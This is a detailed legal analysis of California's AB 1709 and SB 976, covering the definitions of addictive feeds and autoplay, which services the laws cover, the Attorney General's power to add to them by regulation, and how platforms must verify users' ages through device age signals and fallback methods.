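The autoplay condition changes little for users under 16, since AB 1709 also bans autoplay as a separate feature. It matters more for users aged 16 and 17. SB 976 has the same condition but does not separately ban autoplay, so a date-ordered video feed of followed accounts counts as addictive and requires a parent's consent if the videos start by themselves.

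### How the wording differs from the 2024 law's

The opening clause of the definition is identical in SB 976 (California Legislature, *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, reproduced by Public.Law) and the June 2026 amendments to AB 1709. The two differ in their exceptions and in the definitions of the terms those exceptions use.

| Point | SB 976 | AB 1709, as amended in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
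| Combining exceptions | They can apply "alone or in combination with one another" | No such phrase |
| Ranking needed to comply with the law | Only SB 976 and its regulations | Any state or federal law |
| Other information "permitted by this chapter" when a user requests media | Refers to SB 976's chapter | Refers to AB 1709's chapter |
| "Media" | Text, audio, an image or a video | No definition |
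| "User" | A person who uses the service, but not its operator or the operator's agents | A natural person who lives in California and accesses, or seeks to create an account on, a covered platform |

The remaining changes are stylistic. AB 1709 has "that media" where SB 976 has "such media", drops a comma from the exception for information not tied to the user, and rewords the condition about audio and video without changing its meaning.

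AB 1709 omits SB 976's phrase about combinations, which could cause trouble. If Ana searches for "volcano" with captions on, and her phone signals that she is a minor, a platform might use all three pieces of information to choose her results. SB 976 plainly allows this. Under AB 1709, a strict reader could argue that "the information" must consist either of search terms or of settings and signals, not a mixture. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would make it unlawful to screen a child's search results by age, which the legislature clearly did not want. Still, courts sometimes treat the omission of words from an earlier statute as deliberate, and the Attorney General could settle the point by regulation with little effort.

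AB 1709's wider exception for legal compliance will help platforms less than it seems to, because SB 976 also applies to children under 16 and its own exception covers only ranking that SB 976 requires. A platform that ranked posts to comply with another California statute would therefore be covered by AB 1709's exception but could still need a parent's consent under SB 976. A judge would look for a way to reconcile the two laws.

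The strangest difference is AB 1709's definition of "user". Read literally, it means that media in a feed count only if they were generated or shared by natural persons in California, which excludes companies. The drafters were presumably thinking of the children who watch a feed, not the people who post to it. Even the literal reading would help a large platform almost not at all, because any busy feed will include at least two posts by people in California, which is enough to satisfy "multiple pieces". A small service whose contributors all live abroad would have a better argument that its feed isn't covered.

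### Hard cases

For most common designs the text gives an answer without much interpretation. The last column of the table marks where it does not.

| Feed | Addictive feed? | Text or reading? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's For You page | Yes | Text |
| Followed accounts, newest first, no automatic playback | No | Text, and the Ninth Circuit agreed |
| The same accounts, re-ranked by what the user is likely to enjoy | Yes | Text |
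| A trending list identical for everyone | No | Text |
| A trending list for the city saved in the user's profile | Yes | Text |
| A trending list for a city guessed for one visit and then discarded | No | A reading, because neither law defines "persistently" |
| Search results shaped by watch history | Yes | Text |
| A studio's catalog of its own films, arranged for each viewer | No | Text |
| A catalog of films licensed from other studios | Probably not | A reading of "users" |
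| AI-generated videos that the company makes and shows | No | Text, if no user shares them |
| AI-generated videos that users post, ranked for each viewer | Yes | Text |

TikTok's For You feed closely fits the definition of an addictive feed. One of TikTok's witnesses told the district court that the company's system scores and ranks videos to find the ones "most interesting and informative" to the person watching. TikTok disputes whether the state may restrict such a feed.

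NetChoice argued that SB 976 left it unclear whether a feed of followed accounts counts as addictive. Nelson disagreed, saying "There is no uncertainty." He said the exception applies if a user asks to see a creator's posts and the platform merely lists them. He did not discuss automatic playback in that passage, so his answer holds only for a feed that also meets the exception's condition on automatic playback.

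The Ninth Circuit accepted that it may sometimes be hard to tell whether a platform has used more than the list of follows. Suppose Ben follows his sister and 40 bakers. If he marks his sister as a favorite and the app puts her first, he has expressly asked for that priority. If the app puts her first because he always opens her pictures, it has used other information about him and the feed counts as addictive, even though the screen looks the same to Ben. The platform could also sort posts from all 41 accounts by their total number of likes, since that number isn't information about Ben in particular. Nelson treated borderline facts like these as "close cases", which do not make a law unconstitutionally vague as long as its criteria are clear.

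The two location-based lists might show exactly the same posts. Yet a child in Fresno who saved her city would get an addictive feed, while a child whose city the site detected anew on each visit would not. A company could argue that the saved city is exempt as "technical information concerning the user's device", but that reading is weak because a home city describes where a person lives and reveals little about a phone. The result is awkward for defenders of the definition, because the legislature probably wasn't thinking of a list of popular posts about Fresno when its findings compared social media to slot machines.

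The search exception covers only the terms Ana types. If she searches for "fractions" and the platform puts a certain teacher first because she watched him last week, her watch history has shaped the order, and no exception covers that history. The platform can order the results by how well they match the query and how popular they are overall.

A streaming studio can use the same prediction methods as TikTok to recommend its own films and stay outside the definition, because users neither made nor shared the films. Licensed films are slightly less certain, because SB 976 excludes only the operator and its agents from "users". A studio that sells its films to the service under a contract doesn't look like a user, but one that uploads them through an ordinary account looks a lot like one. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media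 Features* that New York's similar definition could reach apps, games and streaming services. That is possible for services that also carry users' posts, such as live broadcasts by players, but much less plausible for a service that offers only a film library.

Nelson wrote that the Ninth Circuit could only guess, on the evidence before it, whether the definition covered ESPN.com, wsj.com, neopets.com, chess.com and Airbnb. The court was criticizing NetChoice's thin record, not the definition's wording, but the list shows how far beyond TikTok and Instagram a definition based on data can extend.

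Feeds of AI-generated videos, by contrast, can fall outside the definition. A company could stop relying on users' posts and have its own software generate clips to suit each viewer's history. That service could be more closely personalized than For You is today, but it would not be an addictive feed under either law, because SB 976 excludes the operator from "users" and AB 1709 limits the term to natural persons. The definition would apply again if the company mixed in a few clips that users had posted and ranked them in the same way. Who "generated" a video is an open question when a viewer types a sentence and the company's software produces the pictures. The question matters only for videos that no user shares, because sharing also meets the definition.

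### Why the definition looks at data instead of addiction

None of these answers depends on whether anyone is addicted. A platform can't take its feed out of the definition by showing that teenagers close it after five minutes. Nor does the length of the feed matter: an endless page of followed accounts in date order, without automatic playback, is not an addictive feed. (AB 1709 does describe addictive features in general as "psychologically exploitative". Whether those words add anything for a prosecutor to prove is a separate question from what counts as a feed.)

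The best argument for this approach is that an engineer can list the inputs to a ranking system and tell, before launch, whether it uses information about the viewer. A test based on measured addiction would require experts to agree on what addiction to a feed is. It would also require studies of each app, mostly with data the company holds, and the results might change with every redesign. Such a test would also have been harder to defend in court. NetChoice argued that the word "addictive" was pejorative and lacked any standard. Nelson answered that a bare ban on "addictive" algorithms might be vague, but that SB 976 defines the term without relying on the word or a synonym. He thought that whether the label matches a scientific definition was a policy question for the legislature.

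A data test names no topic, which helps the state in court, and minors can still see the posts themselves. Nelson observed that they can search for other people's content or follow its creator. When the bill passed, EPIC (2026) praised the legislature on similar grounds, for regulating the design of platforms while preserving young people's access to them.

Critics can fairly reply that the definition is a poor match for the harm. EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026) objects that the bill labels basic tools "addictive" and draws broad conclusions from unsettled science. The definition does label feeds addictive without requiring proof that they are. But if the science is unsettled, that is also a reason not to require such proof in every case, so this objection counts more against the law's name, and perhaps against having the law at all, than against its drafting.

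The more damaging problem is that the definition treats protective uses of a child's data like any other. Suppose a platform notices that a 15-year-old keeps stopping at posts about extreme dieting and starts showing her fewer of them. The platform is selecting media based on her previous interactions. Its feed therefore counts as addictive unless she asked not to see those posts or a law required the platform to hide them. Google makes a broader version of this complaint in its suit against AB 1709, arguing that the law would "frustrate YouTube's efforts" to give younger users safe and enriching experiences (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

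This objection is sound, but its weight depends on what platforms do with the data. Davila noted, citing the state's brief, that the companies' recommender systems may promote self-harm content that their own rules condemn. A platform that stops using the 15-year-old's history altogether can't steer her toward dieting posts or away from them. It can still remove the worst of those posts for everyone, or for all users whose devices signal that they are minors.

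The legislature could have avoided some of this misfit by adding an exception for topics that a user expressly picks, and another for using a child's history only to show her less of something harmful. The first would be simpler to write and check, and it would let the 14-year-old have her astronomy feed without letting the platform track how long she looks at each picture. The second would need careful limits, since a platform could describe almost any ranking as a way of showing less of whatever it ranks lower.

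## Autoplay, later additions and which services are covered

AB 1709 keeps three "addictive features" from users under 16: an addictive feed, autoplay, and any other feature that the Attorney General defines as addictive by regulation. The list is in Section 22682(a), which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *AB 1709* (2026). It also determines which companies have to comply, because the law applies to services that offer an addictive feature as a significant part of what they do.

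### Autoplay

AB 1709 doesn't define autoplay. On a video site, the word usually means that another video starts when one ends. It can also mean that a clip starts as soon as the user scrolls to it.

The wider meaning of "autoplay" fits the rest of the statute better. Two exceptions to the feed definition are unavailable if audio or video is "automatically played", which includes clips that start as the user scrolls. Meta seems to understand autoplay in much the same way. In its suit against AB 1709, it promises minors and their parents an option to turn off the automatic playing of audio and video, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta v. Bonta* (2026). "Autoplay" is the common noun for playing automatically, which answers an argument a company could make, that legislators who used two different expressions must have meant two different things.

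A video that starts when a user taps its thumbnail presumably isn't autoplay, because the user requested it. A slideshow of friends' photos that advances by itself is harder to classify, because it advances without the user's input but plays no audio or video.

Unlike the ban on feeds, the ban on autoplay applies no matter who made the video. A studio's catalog of its own films is not an addictive feed, even if the studio tailors it closely to each viewer. But if the studio runs a covered platform, it can't have the app automatically start the next video for a 14-year-old.

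The autoplay ban also has no exceptions of its own. If a student under 16 wants ten numbered chemistry lessons to play one after another, a covered platform cannot do that for her, even if she or her mother asks. Meta challenges the autoplay ban in separate counts of its complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*), so a court could block either the autoplay ban or the feed ban and leave the other in force.

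### Infinite scroll and notifications

The list does not include infinite scroll or notifications. The amendments that the California Senate Judiciary Committee published in June removed both from the April version of the bill, along with their "functional equivalents".

The April bill did not ban notifications or endless scrolling in themselves. It banned accounts on platforms with an addictive feed, and used the wider term "addictive feature" only in describing when the Attorney General could change which platforms the law covered. Once legislators barred platforms from providing an "addictive feature", keeping the longer, open-ended list would have exposed companies to penalties for features that nobody had named. That is a plausible reason for shortening the list, though the committee's analysis doesn't give one.

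Press reports continued to describe the longer list. The morning after the final vote, KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reported that the bill would prohibit "endless scrolling and autoplaying videos". Meta's complaint identifies only personalized feeds and autoplay as features named in the law, even though Meta has an incentive to describe the law as broadly as it can.

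The mistake is easy to make because endless scroll and addictive feeds usually come together. *AG Proposes Rules Restricting Children's Social Media Use*, an article on New York's similar law, describes an addictive feed as one that recommends posts "in an endless stream" based on data about the user. If an Instagram page never ends because the company keeps adding posts based on a child's past activity, AB 1709 bans the page as an addictive feed, which also removes the endless scroll. The law also bans showing under-16s an endless page of clips that start automatically, because that is autoplay, no matter who chose the clips.

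A page can still lawfully load more posts whenever the user nears the bottom, as long as it doesn't rank them by data about her or play them automatically. It might show posts from the accounts she follows in date order, or the most popular photographs in the country. New posts from followed accounts eventually run out, but popular photographs may not, so a platform could keep a 13-year-old scrolling through them for hours without violating AB 1709.

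AB 1709 allows notifications at any hour. SB 976 restricts them at night and during school, but courts have blocked those limits for now.

### Whether the state must prove that a feature is exploitative

The definition of an addictive feature first describes the items it lists as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". This wording could just express the legislature's judgment of feeds and autoplay, or it could set conditions that the state must prove in each case. Under the second reading, autoplay would count only if it is exploitative, its designers meant it to maximize engagement, and compulsive use was foreseeable.

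The choice would matter a great deal to an ordinary video site. Suppose a site for home-repair videos starts another video five seconds after each one ends, autoplay is a significant part of the service, and a 13-year-old in Fresno watches with it on.

If the words are a description, a prosecutor would need to show only that the site played videos automatically to a user under 16 and, to collect a penalty, that the violation was knowing or negligent. A screen recording and the site's account records might be enough. The site could not defend itself by showing that the child watched for only ten minutes.

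If the words are conditions, the prosecutor also needs evidence about psychology and design. Suppose the company's own test found that autoplay raised average viewing from 40 minutes a day to 46, and managers kept the feature for that reason. That would be good evidence that the company meant to maximize engagement, but weak evidence of compulsive use, because viewers may have spent the extra six minutes on a second video about the same leaking tap. Both sides would call experts, and the answer might differ between sites. A large platform whose employees had compared its product to a slot machine could lose while the repair site won, even if both used the same five-second timer.

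The best argument for treating the words as conditions is that courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. Legislators rewrote this sentence in the summer and could have deleted the words if they had wanted only a list. "Exploitative" and "compulsive" are also strong words for every autoplay setting on every site.

The wording is still more naturally read as a description than as a further test. The statute defines an addictive feature as "any of the following" features and then names them, which treats the named items as already exploitative. In the April version, the same words were the test, and the features listed after them were only examples. The amendments turned those examples into a closed list. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the result as feeds, autoplay and whatever the Attorney General adds, without mentioning a further test, and EFF read it the same way.

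Companies also need to know in advance which features count as addictive, because a covered platform must check a user's age before providing one. If a feature counted as addictive only after the state had proved its effects in court, a company couldn't know until then whether it had to check anyone's age, or even whether it was a covered platform.

On this reading, the opening words still give a court a reason to exclude trivial cases from "autoplay", such as a silent clip that loops behind the visiting hours on a museum's website. They also limit what the Attorney General can add to the list.

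Meta may argue for the broader reading and California for the narrower one, the reverse of what one would expect. Meta says the bans are too broad because they apply to all minors, no matter how long they spend online. That complaint is strongest if the state never has to prove compulsive use. California could answer it by adopting the narrower reading, but its prosecutors would then have to prove compulsive use whenever they sued a platform.

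### Which services are covered

A covered platform is a website, online service or app that offers or provides an addictive feature "as a significant part of the service". The definition includes social media platforms but isn't limited to them. The legislature took most of this wording from SB 976, as the Assembly privacy committee explained in April.

SB 976 and the April bill cover a service only if it has an addictive feed. The final text of AB 1709 covers a service with any addictive feature, so it can apply to one that has autoplay but no feed.

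The law doesn't define "significant" or set a minimum number of users, share of viewing time or amount of revenue. It also applies whether or not a service is aimed at children, so a professional network with a personalized feed for adults is a covered platform and has to keep that feed from any 15-year-old who joins.

The law does not cover two kinds of service. The first is a service where interactions between users "are limited to commercial transactions or to consumer reviews", or to a mix of the two. The second is a service that operates a feed primarily for cloud storage, such as an app that backs up a family's photos and displays them in a stream.

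For five familiar kinds of service, the test gives these results:

| Service | Feature that might count | Covered platform? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Personalized recommendations and autoplay | Yes |
| Messaging app with a small video tab | Personalized videos in the tab | Probably not, while the tab stays small |
| Music service with licensed songs | Songs that follow one another automatically | Unclear, because the law doesn't define autoplay |
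| Game with user-made levels | Levels recommended from a player's history | Yes, if players mainly find levels that way |
| Shopping site with customer reviews | Personalized product listings | No |

YouTube is the easiest case. In *Veitch Declaration*, a statement about YouTube for the first lawsuit against SB 976, Veitch (2024) accepted only that Google and YouTube "may be subject to" that law. Senate staff later argued in a footnote that YouTube is a social media platform. Under AB 1709 as enacted, that label doesn't matter, because recommendations are a large part of the service. Google and YouTube evidently expect the law to apply to them, since they have asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing it against their services, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

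Whether the law covers the messaging app depends on whether its video tab is a "significant" part of the service, since private messages are exempt from the feed definition. The tab is hardly significant if one user in fifty opens it, but it plainly is if teenagers spend half their time in the app there. Between those extremes, each side can choose the measure that suits it. If the tab takes up 5% of users' time but brings in 60% of the company's advertising revenue, the company's lawyers can cite its share of time to argue that it is minor, while a prosecutor can cite its share of revenue to argue that it is central.

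If the tab is too small to count, the app isn't a covered platform and can show a 12-year-old the same kind of personalized videos that TikTok must withhold from her. The exemption makes sense for a company trying out a minor feature, but less sense for the child, who may be one of the few people who use the tab constantly.

The music service probably has no addictive feed, because record companies supply the songs and most likely don't count as "users". But it plays one song after another, and continuous music is most of what people pay for. The exceptions to the feed definition refer to audio as well as video, so a court couldn't easily interpret autoplay as covering only video. Read literally, the ban might stop a 15-year-old from hearing an album through without tapping each track.

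A court would look for a way to avoid that result. It could hold that someone who presses play on an album has requested every song on it, and that autoplay begins only when the app continues with songs she didn't choose. It could also rely on the words about compulsive use to exclude ordinary listening. A service where musicians upload their own tracks is in a weaker position, because ranking those tracks by a listener's history also creates a feed.

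Whether the game is covered depends largely on whether a level is "media". A playable level is more than the text, audio, images and video that SB 976 counts as media. But players usually choose a level from a page of titles and pictures made by other players, and those are media even under the narrow definition. If the company arranges that page by what each player has enjoyed, the page is probably an addictive feed. That feed is a significant part of a game that consists mostly of user-made levels, but not of a game with 40 studio-designed missions and a side menu of fans' work.

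The shopping site can personalize its listings because its users only trade with and review one another. It could lose that exclusion by adding a forum, or a stream of videos where shoppers show off purchases and comment on one another's clothes. Even a question-and-answer box under a product could end the exclusion, because strictly speaking it is neither a sale nor a review. But the site would be a covered platform only if it also had an addictive feature that formed a significant part of the service, and a question-and-answer box is unlikely to be one.

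This exclusion may also help film services, which the autoplay test would otherwise cover. If subscribers can't interact at all, or can only review films, none of their interactions go beyond what the exclusion allows. This argument works on a literal reading, but legislators were presumably thinking of shops and review sites. The state could also answer that the exclusion is meant for services whose users interact with one another.

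### The Attorney General's power to widen the law

The Attorney General can settle many of these questions by regulation. Section 22685 allows regulations that implement the chapter and further "the purpose of protecting minors online", including ones that add features to the list or change which services count as covered platforms.

The Assembly privacy committee wrote that the power over covered platforms would keep the law "evergreen". A fiscal analysis from the California Legislature also said regulations were expected to "keep pace with evolving platform features", and warned of significant continuing costs to the state's Department of Justice. This approach is sensible because if companies replaced autoplay with another feature that held children's attention as well, the Attorney General could act without waiting for another bill.

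Any feature the Attorney General adds should have to fit the description at the head of the list, so EFF overstates the power a little when it reads the law as forbidding whatever the Attorney General designates. A rule declaring private messaging or large print addictive would be open to challenge, while one on infinite scroll would be much easier to defend. The legislature's findings name infinite scroll and notifications among the features that mirror "behavioral reinforcement systems associated with addiction".

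The state has the stronger argument. A company would answer that legislators considered both features and removed them, but the same amendment gave the Attorney General the power to add features. Legislators therefore seem to have left the decision to the Attorney General rather than decided that scrolling was harmless. The litigation over SB 976's limits would be a more immediate obstacle to a new rule on notifications.

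The Attorney General can change which services are covered only after determining that the change is necessary to make the law apply to services that "make addictive features available" to users under 16. That phrase doesn't require the feature to be significant, so a regulation could extend to the messaging app's small video tab. The condition favors covering more services, and it would be hard to use it to exempt any. The exclusions for shopping and cloud storage look safer from change because the general definition of a covered platform is expressly "subject to regulations", but the sentence that creates the exclusions is not.

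Regulations can also make room for some uses of a child's data. In the enacted text, the last exception to the feed definition covers ranking that is necessary to comply with AB 1709 or its regulations. If the Attorney General required platforms to screen adult material out of younger users' accounts, a platform could use a child's recorded age to do it. (The June draft had exempted ranking needed to comply with any state or federal law. The enacted text is narrower on that point, but it restores SB 976's statement that the exceptions can apply in combination.)

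The Attorney General doesn't have to use these powers, and AB 1709 sets no deadline. The rules that Bonta's office proposed in May 2026 would implement SB 976 and cover age checks and parental consent, according to the California Attorney General's page on the rulemaking. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) describes them similarly. The proposed rules don't define autoplay or a significant part of a service for AB 1709.

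Bonta had not added any features to AB 1709's list when Meta sued on November 4, according to Bot Mutiny. California agencies ordinarily must allow 45 days for public comment before they adopt a regulation, and a separate state office then reviews it. Unless Bonta uses an emergency procedure, the law will probably take effect in January with only feeds and autoplay listed as addictive features. According to Rijo, Meta's complaint challenges those two features but not the power to add others.

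## How platforms must determine a user's age

Section 22684 of AB 1709 requires a covered platform to verify a user's age before providing an addictive feature, such as autoplay, even if the user is an adult. The platform must do this under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), a 2025 law under which phones and computers send apps the user's age bracket. If that system doesn't supply an age, the platform determines the user's age under SB 976 instead.

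A platform's duty to determine a user's age depends on the feature it provides. For example, Section 22684 does not require a platform to determine a visitor's age if it shows everyone the same list of popular videos and plays nothing until the visitor taps.

The Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect on the same day as AB 1709 and SB 976's age determination requirement (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*). Platforms therefore have to connect to the new age signal and act on it at the same time.

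### From the device's setup to the app

The Act moves the question about age from the app to the device. Its current text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, sets out this process:

1. An adult sets up an account on a new phone, tablet or computer. The company behind the operating system, such as Apple or Google, must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user. If that user is a child, a parent or guardian is supposed to answer.
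2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads an app and opens it, the app's developer must request the age signal from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer receives the bracket, without a name or birth date, and must use it to comply with any law that depends on age.

The legislature copied the age brackets from California's consumer privacy law, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). One of the dividing lines is at 16, which is also the cutoff for AB 1709's ban.

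No one verifies the age given at setup. The account holder only has to "indicate" an age, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide to the Act. Utah, by contrast, requires app stores to verify age using commercially available methods.

A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This also applies on the company's website when the user has an account there, so TikTok can't treat the same girl as 14 in its app and as an adult on its site.

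The signal is the "primary indicator" of a user's age, but a developer must depart from it if the developer's own records contain "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong. The Act gives the example of a parent telling a service the age of a child who has a profile on the family's account. Evidence is ordinarily clear and convincing if it shows that something is highly probable. A user's post about her 14th birthday party might meet that standard, but a statistical model's estimate that she has a 65% chance of being under 16 probably wouldn't.

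Companies may not prompt users to change the age on a device. This stops a company from coaching children to say they are 18, but it also seems to stop a company that suspects a false age from asking the user to correct it.

The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation of the Act and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for an incorrect signal. The Act doesn't specify whether that protection extends to penalties under other laws, such as AB 1709.

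### What AB 1856 changed

Newsom signed AB 1856, which amends the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), on the same day as AB 1709. AB 1856's most useful change for AB 1709 is to remove the act's definition of a "user" as a child who is the main user of a device. The act contained that definition even though its age brackets, as set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.501*, were meant to cover every age. AB 1709 requires platforms to verify adults too, so it needs an age signal that plainly applies to them.

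The amendments also limit the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature, and forbid anyone from requesting a signal that the law doesn't require. The amended Act doesn't apply to people who distribute operating systems under licenses that let anyone copy, change and share them. Most versions of Linux have such licenses.

By July, legislators had dropped a larger change from the bill. The May version would have created a parallel age signal for browsers and for websites that must verify age, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026). EFF (2026) welcomed the removal as a relief for people who just want to browse the web, but it may be worse for the privacy of people who visit a covered platform. A person who watches YouTube in a browser without an account sends no age signal, so YouTube has to use SB 976's methods if it wants to show that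 person a personalized feed, and some of those methods require much more information than an age bracket.

Devices set up before 2027 may also lack an age signal. Operating system companies have until July 1, 2027 to provide a way to enter an age on these devices. Under the Act, they must "allow" the account holder to enter one, whereas setup on a new device must require it. Developers have until the same date to request signals for many apps that users already have. As a result, a large share of phones may send no age signal in the first half of 2027, and some may never send one.

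### The fallback: SB 976's age determination

SB 976, as Public.Law reproduces it, doesn't say which methods let a platform "reasonably" determine that a user is not a minor. The rules that Bonta's office proposed in May, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations*, give these examples:

- The platform can estimate age from a person's face, voice or movements.
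- It can infer age from data about the user, such as behavior on the service.
- It can accept a cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets a user show that verified records put her over 18 without revealing anything else.
- It can check government identification, as long as it also offers another method. It may never insist on an ID.
- It can use a method that satisfies an international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566.

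A platform may not rely on the user's own claim to be an adult, on terms of service that exclude minors, or on a payment method that minors can use. If a check is inconclusive, the platform can't treat the user as an adult. It must explain its decision in writing and let people appeal. It must also consider everything it knows about a user, including inferences it draws for marketing. For example, a company that sells advertisers access to a group of likely 15-year-olds can't reasonably conclude that those users are adults.

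Under the proposal, a device signal of 18 or over counts as actual knowledge, so the platform needs no further check unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California Department of Justice expects most businesses to learn users' ages this way. But the department rejects self-declaration because minors can easily claim to be adults. A 14-year-old who types a false birth year into TikTok gives it no reasonable basis for treating her as an adult, but if she types the same year into her own new phone, the phone sends "18 or over" and TikTok can rely on it.

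The system is easier to defend for younger children, whose parents are more likely to set up their phones, but it is much weaker for a 15-year-old who sets up her own.

None of these rules is final. In late November, the California Attorney General's office was still reviewing public comments. Once it submits the rules, the state's Office of Administrative Law has 30 working days to review them, and any substantial change reopens public comment for at least 15 days. Even rules submitted in early December could miss the January 1 deadline. SB 976's requirement to determine users' ages starts that day regardless, so platforms may have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable method.

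The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that the operators with the most users will spend an average of $82,707 on age checks in the first year, plus less than $10,000 on parental consent and reporting. For a service the size of YouTube, that estimate is plausible only if the device signal establishes the age of nearly all users.

### How accurate the checks are

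The proposed rules require methods to be "reasonably effective" and testable but don't set a minimum accuracy. The department considered and rejected a minimum because the technology is changing quickly and because it wanted to leave platforms room to choose. It acknowledged that minimums could have made the requirement clearer. New York's 2025 proposal did set numerical minimums, as Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules clearest and smartest to emerge* reported. New York's final rules, which take effect on January 25, 2027, contain a detailed framework for judging whether a method is accurate enough, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

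California's proposed rules would still require platforms to publish figures on how well their checks identify minors. As an illustration, the department lists false-positive rates that a company might report, meaning the share of minors whom the check wrongly classifies as adults. For 1,000 users at each age, its examples work out as follows:

| True age | Example rate | Minors who pass as adults |
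|---|---|---|
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 20 |
| 16 | 8% | 80 |
| 17 | 15% | 150 |

These figures are neither test results nor limits, and real software has done worse in tests. In comments on the rulemaking, EFF (2025) cited an ongoing evaluation by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which false-positive rates exceeded 40% for 17-year-olds. At that rate, more than 400 of the 1,000 would pass, rather than 150. EFF also cited a 2025 trial for Australia's age limit, in which the technology was slower and less reliable for people with Indigenous or South-East Asian backgrounds. California's proposal would require platforms to correct for known differences of this kind.

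The 40% figure is for an age limit of 18, so it doesn't show how often a 15-year-old would pass for 16. There is little reason to expect software to do well with a limit of 16, since it would again have to detect a difference of a year or less. It is harder to pass for 18 at 15, which is why the example rate falls so steeply from age 17 to age 15.

A platform can reduce the number of minors who pass by requiring a higher estimated age. For example, it could accept a face scan only if the person looks at least 21 and offer everyone else another method. Many 19-year-olds would then have to prove their age a second time.

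### A test for 18 in a law about 16

The device signal works for both SB 976's age limit of 18 and AB 1709's limit of 16, because it has separate brackets for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. The fallback determines only whether the user is an adult, so it works for SB 976's limit but not AB 1709's.

Suppose a 17-year-old whose device sends no age signal wants autoplay, which neither law forbids at her age. The platform checks her face and correctly concludes that she is a minor, but it still doesn't know whether she is 17 or 15. If AB 1709 uses SB 976's age determination exactly as written, the platform can give her autoplay only if it finds that she is an adult. The minimum age for autoplay would then be 18 for everyone whose device sends no signal.

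The other reading is that AB 1709 borrows the methods but applies them to its own age limit, so the platform may check whether the user is at least 16. This reading fits the law better, because the ban expressly covers only users under 16 and nothing suggests that legislators wanted a higher limit for people with old phones. However, it would produce more mistakes, because a 15-year-old who looks a few months older could pass a test for 16 but would probably fail a test for 18.

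For personalized feeds, the mismatch matters mostly when a parent consents. Under SB 976 alone, a platform that has a parent's consent doesn't need to know whether the child is 15 or 17. From January it will need to know, because a parent's consent will no longer allow a personalized feed for a 15-year-old. The proposed rules don't require the platform to ask the parent how old the child is, though that would be the obvious way to find out. The Attorney General could settle both points with a short regulation under AB 1709.

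### Four users

For example, if a 14-year-old gets a new phone in January 2027 and her mother enters the right birth date during setup, the phone sends Instagram the 13-to-15 age bracket when the girl installs the app. Instagram must then withhold the personalized feed and autoplay. The girl never shows anyone an ID or her face. On the day she turns 16, the phone can start sending the next bracket. If her mother had entered only "14", the phone wouldn't have her birthday, and the Act doesn't specify how it should update the bracket. Instagram may request the signal again periodically but doesn't have to at every login, so it could also keep withholding the feed for a while after her birthday.

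A boy of the same age has a phone set to age 18, either because he set it up himself or because an uncle handed it down without resetting it. Instagram receives the signal "18 or over" and can show him the same feed it shows adults, unless its own records clearly contradict the signal, for instance because he gave his real birth date when he opened his account two years earlier. His mother could also report him, and the proposed rules would require the platform to investigate her report in good faith. If nobody reports him and Instagram's records don't clearly contradict the signal, AB 1709 doesn't stop Instagram from showing him the adult feed.

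If a 15-year-old watches YouTube in a browser on the family's laptop without logging in, YouTube doesn't have to request a signal, because she hasn't downloaded YouTube's app there. The browser is also an app and can receive a signal, but its developer may not pass the signal to another company for a purpose the Act doesn't require. If she logs in to an account that she also uses on her phone, YouTube already counts as knowing her age. If she doesn't, YouTube must use the fallback or leave the features off.

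Leaving addictive feeds off is the safer choice on a shared computer. A face scan may correctly show that a girl's father is at the keyboard at seven o'clock, but she could be using the computer by eight. The Digital Age Assurance Act doesn't impose liability when someone other than the main user is on a shared device. That exemption covers only liability under the Act, so a prosecutor could argue that AB 1709's duties still apply.

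The last user is a 45-year-old woman who has never entered her age on her phone, which dates from 2024. If she opened her account in 2008, the platform may not need to ask her for anything, because the account will be at least 18 years old in January 2027, which is good evidence that she is an adult. If she joined last month, the platform can offer a face scan, an ID check or some other method. She can refuse them all. The platform then can't give her a personalized feed or autoplay, but AB 1709 lets it provide the rest of the service, much as it would for a 14-year-old.

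### What the checks reveal about everyone else

To identify users under 16, a platform must sort everyone who gets the features by age, and most of them are adults. This is the main privacy objection to the law. EFF argues that the words "shall verify the age of a user", together with liability for mistakes, will push platforms toward the strictest checks. It expects them to demand IDs or biometric scans, which would end anonymity for many users and create stores of sensitive data that thieves could target. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) raised similar concerns about identity theft and data breaches in response to the SB 976 rules, and added that the checks could favor large companies over small ones.

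EFF's prediction looks too pessimistic for people whose devices send an age signal. The signal reveals much less than a driver's license, which shows a name, photograph, home address and birth date. It gives only one of four age brackets, and nearly all adults share the same one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) calls the signal "non-identifying". The Act also requires developers to treat the signal as the primary indicator of age, so a platform that receives "18 or over" has a good argument that it needn't ask for an ID.

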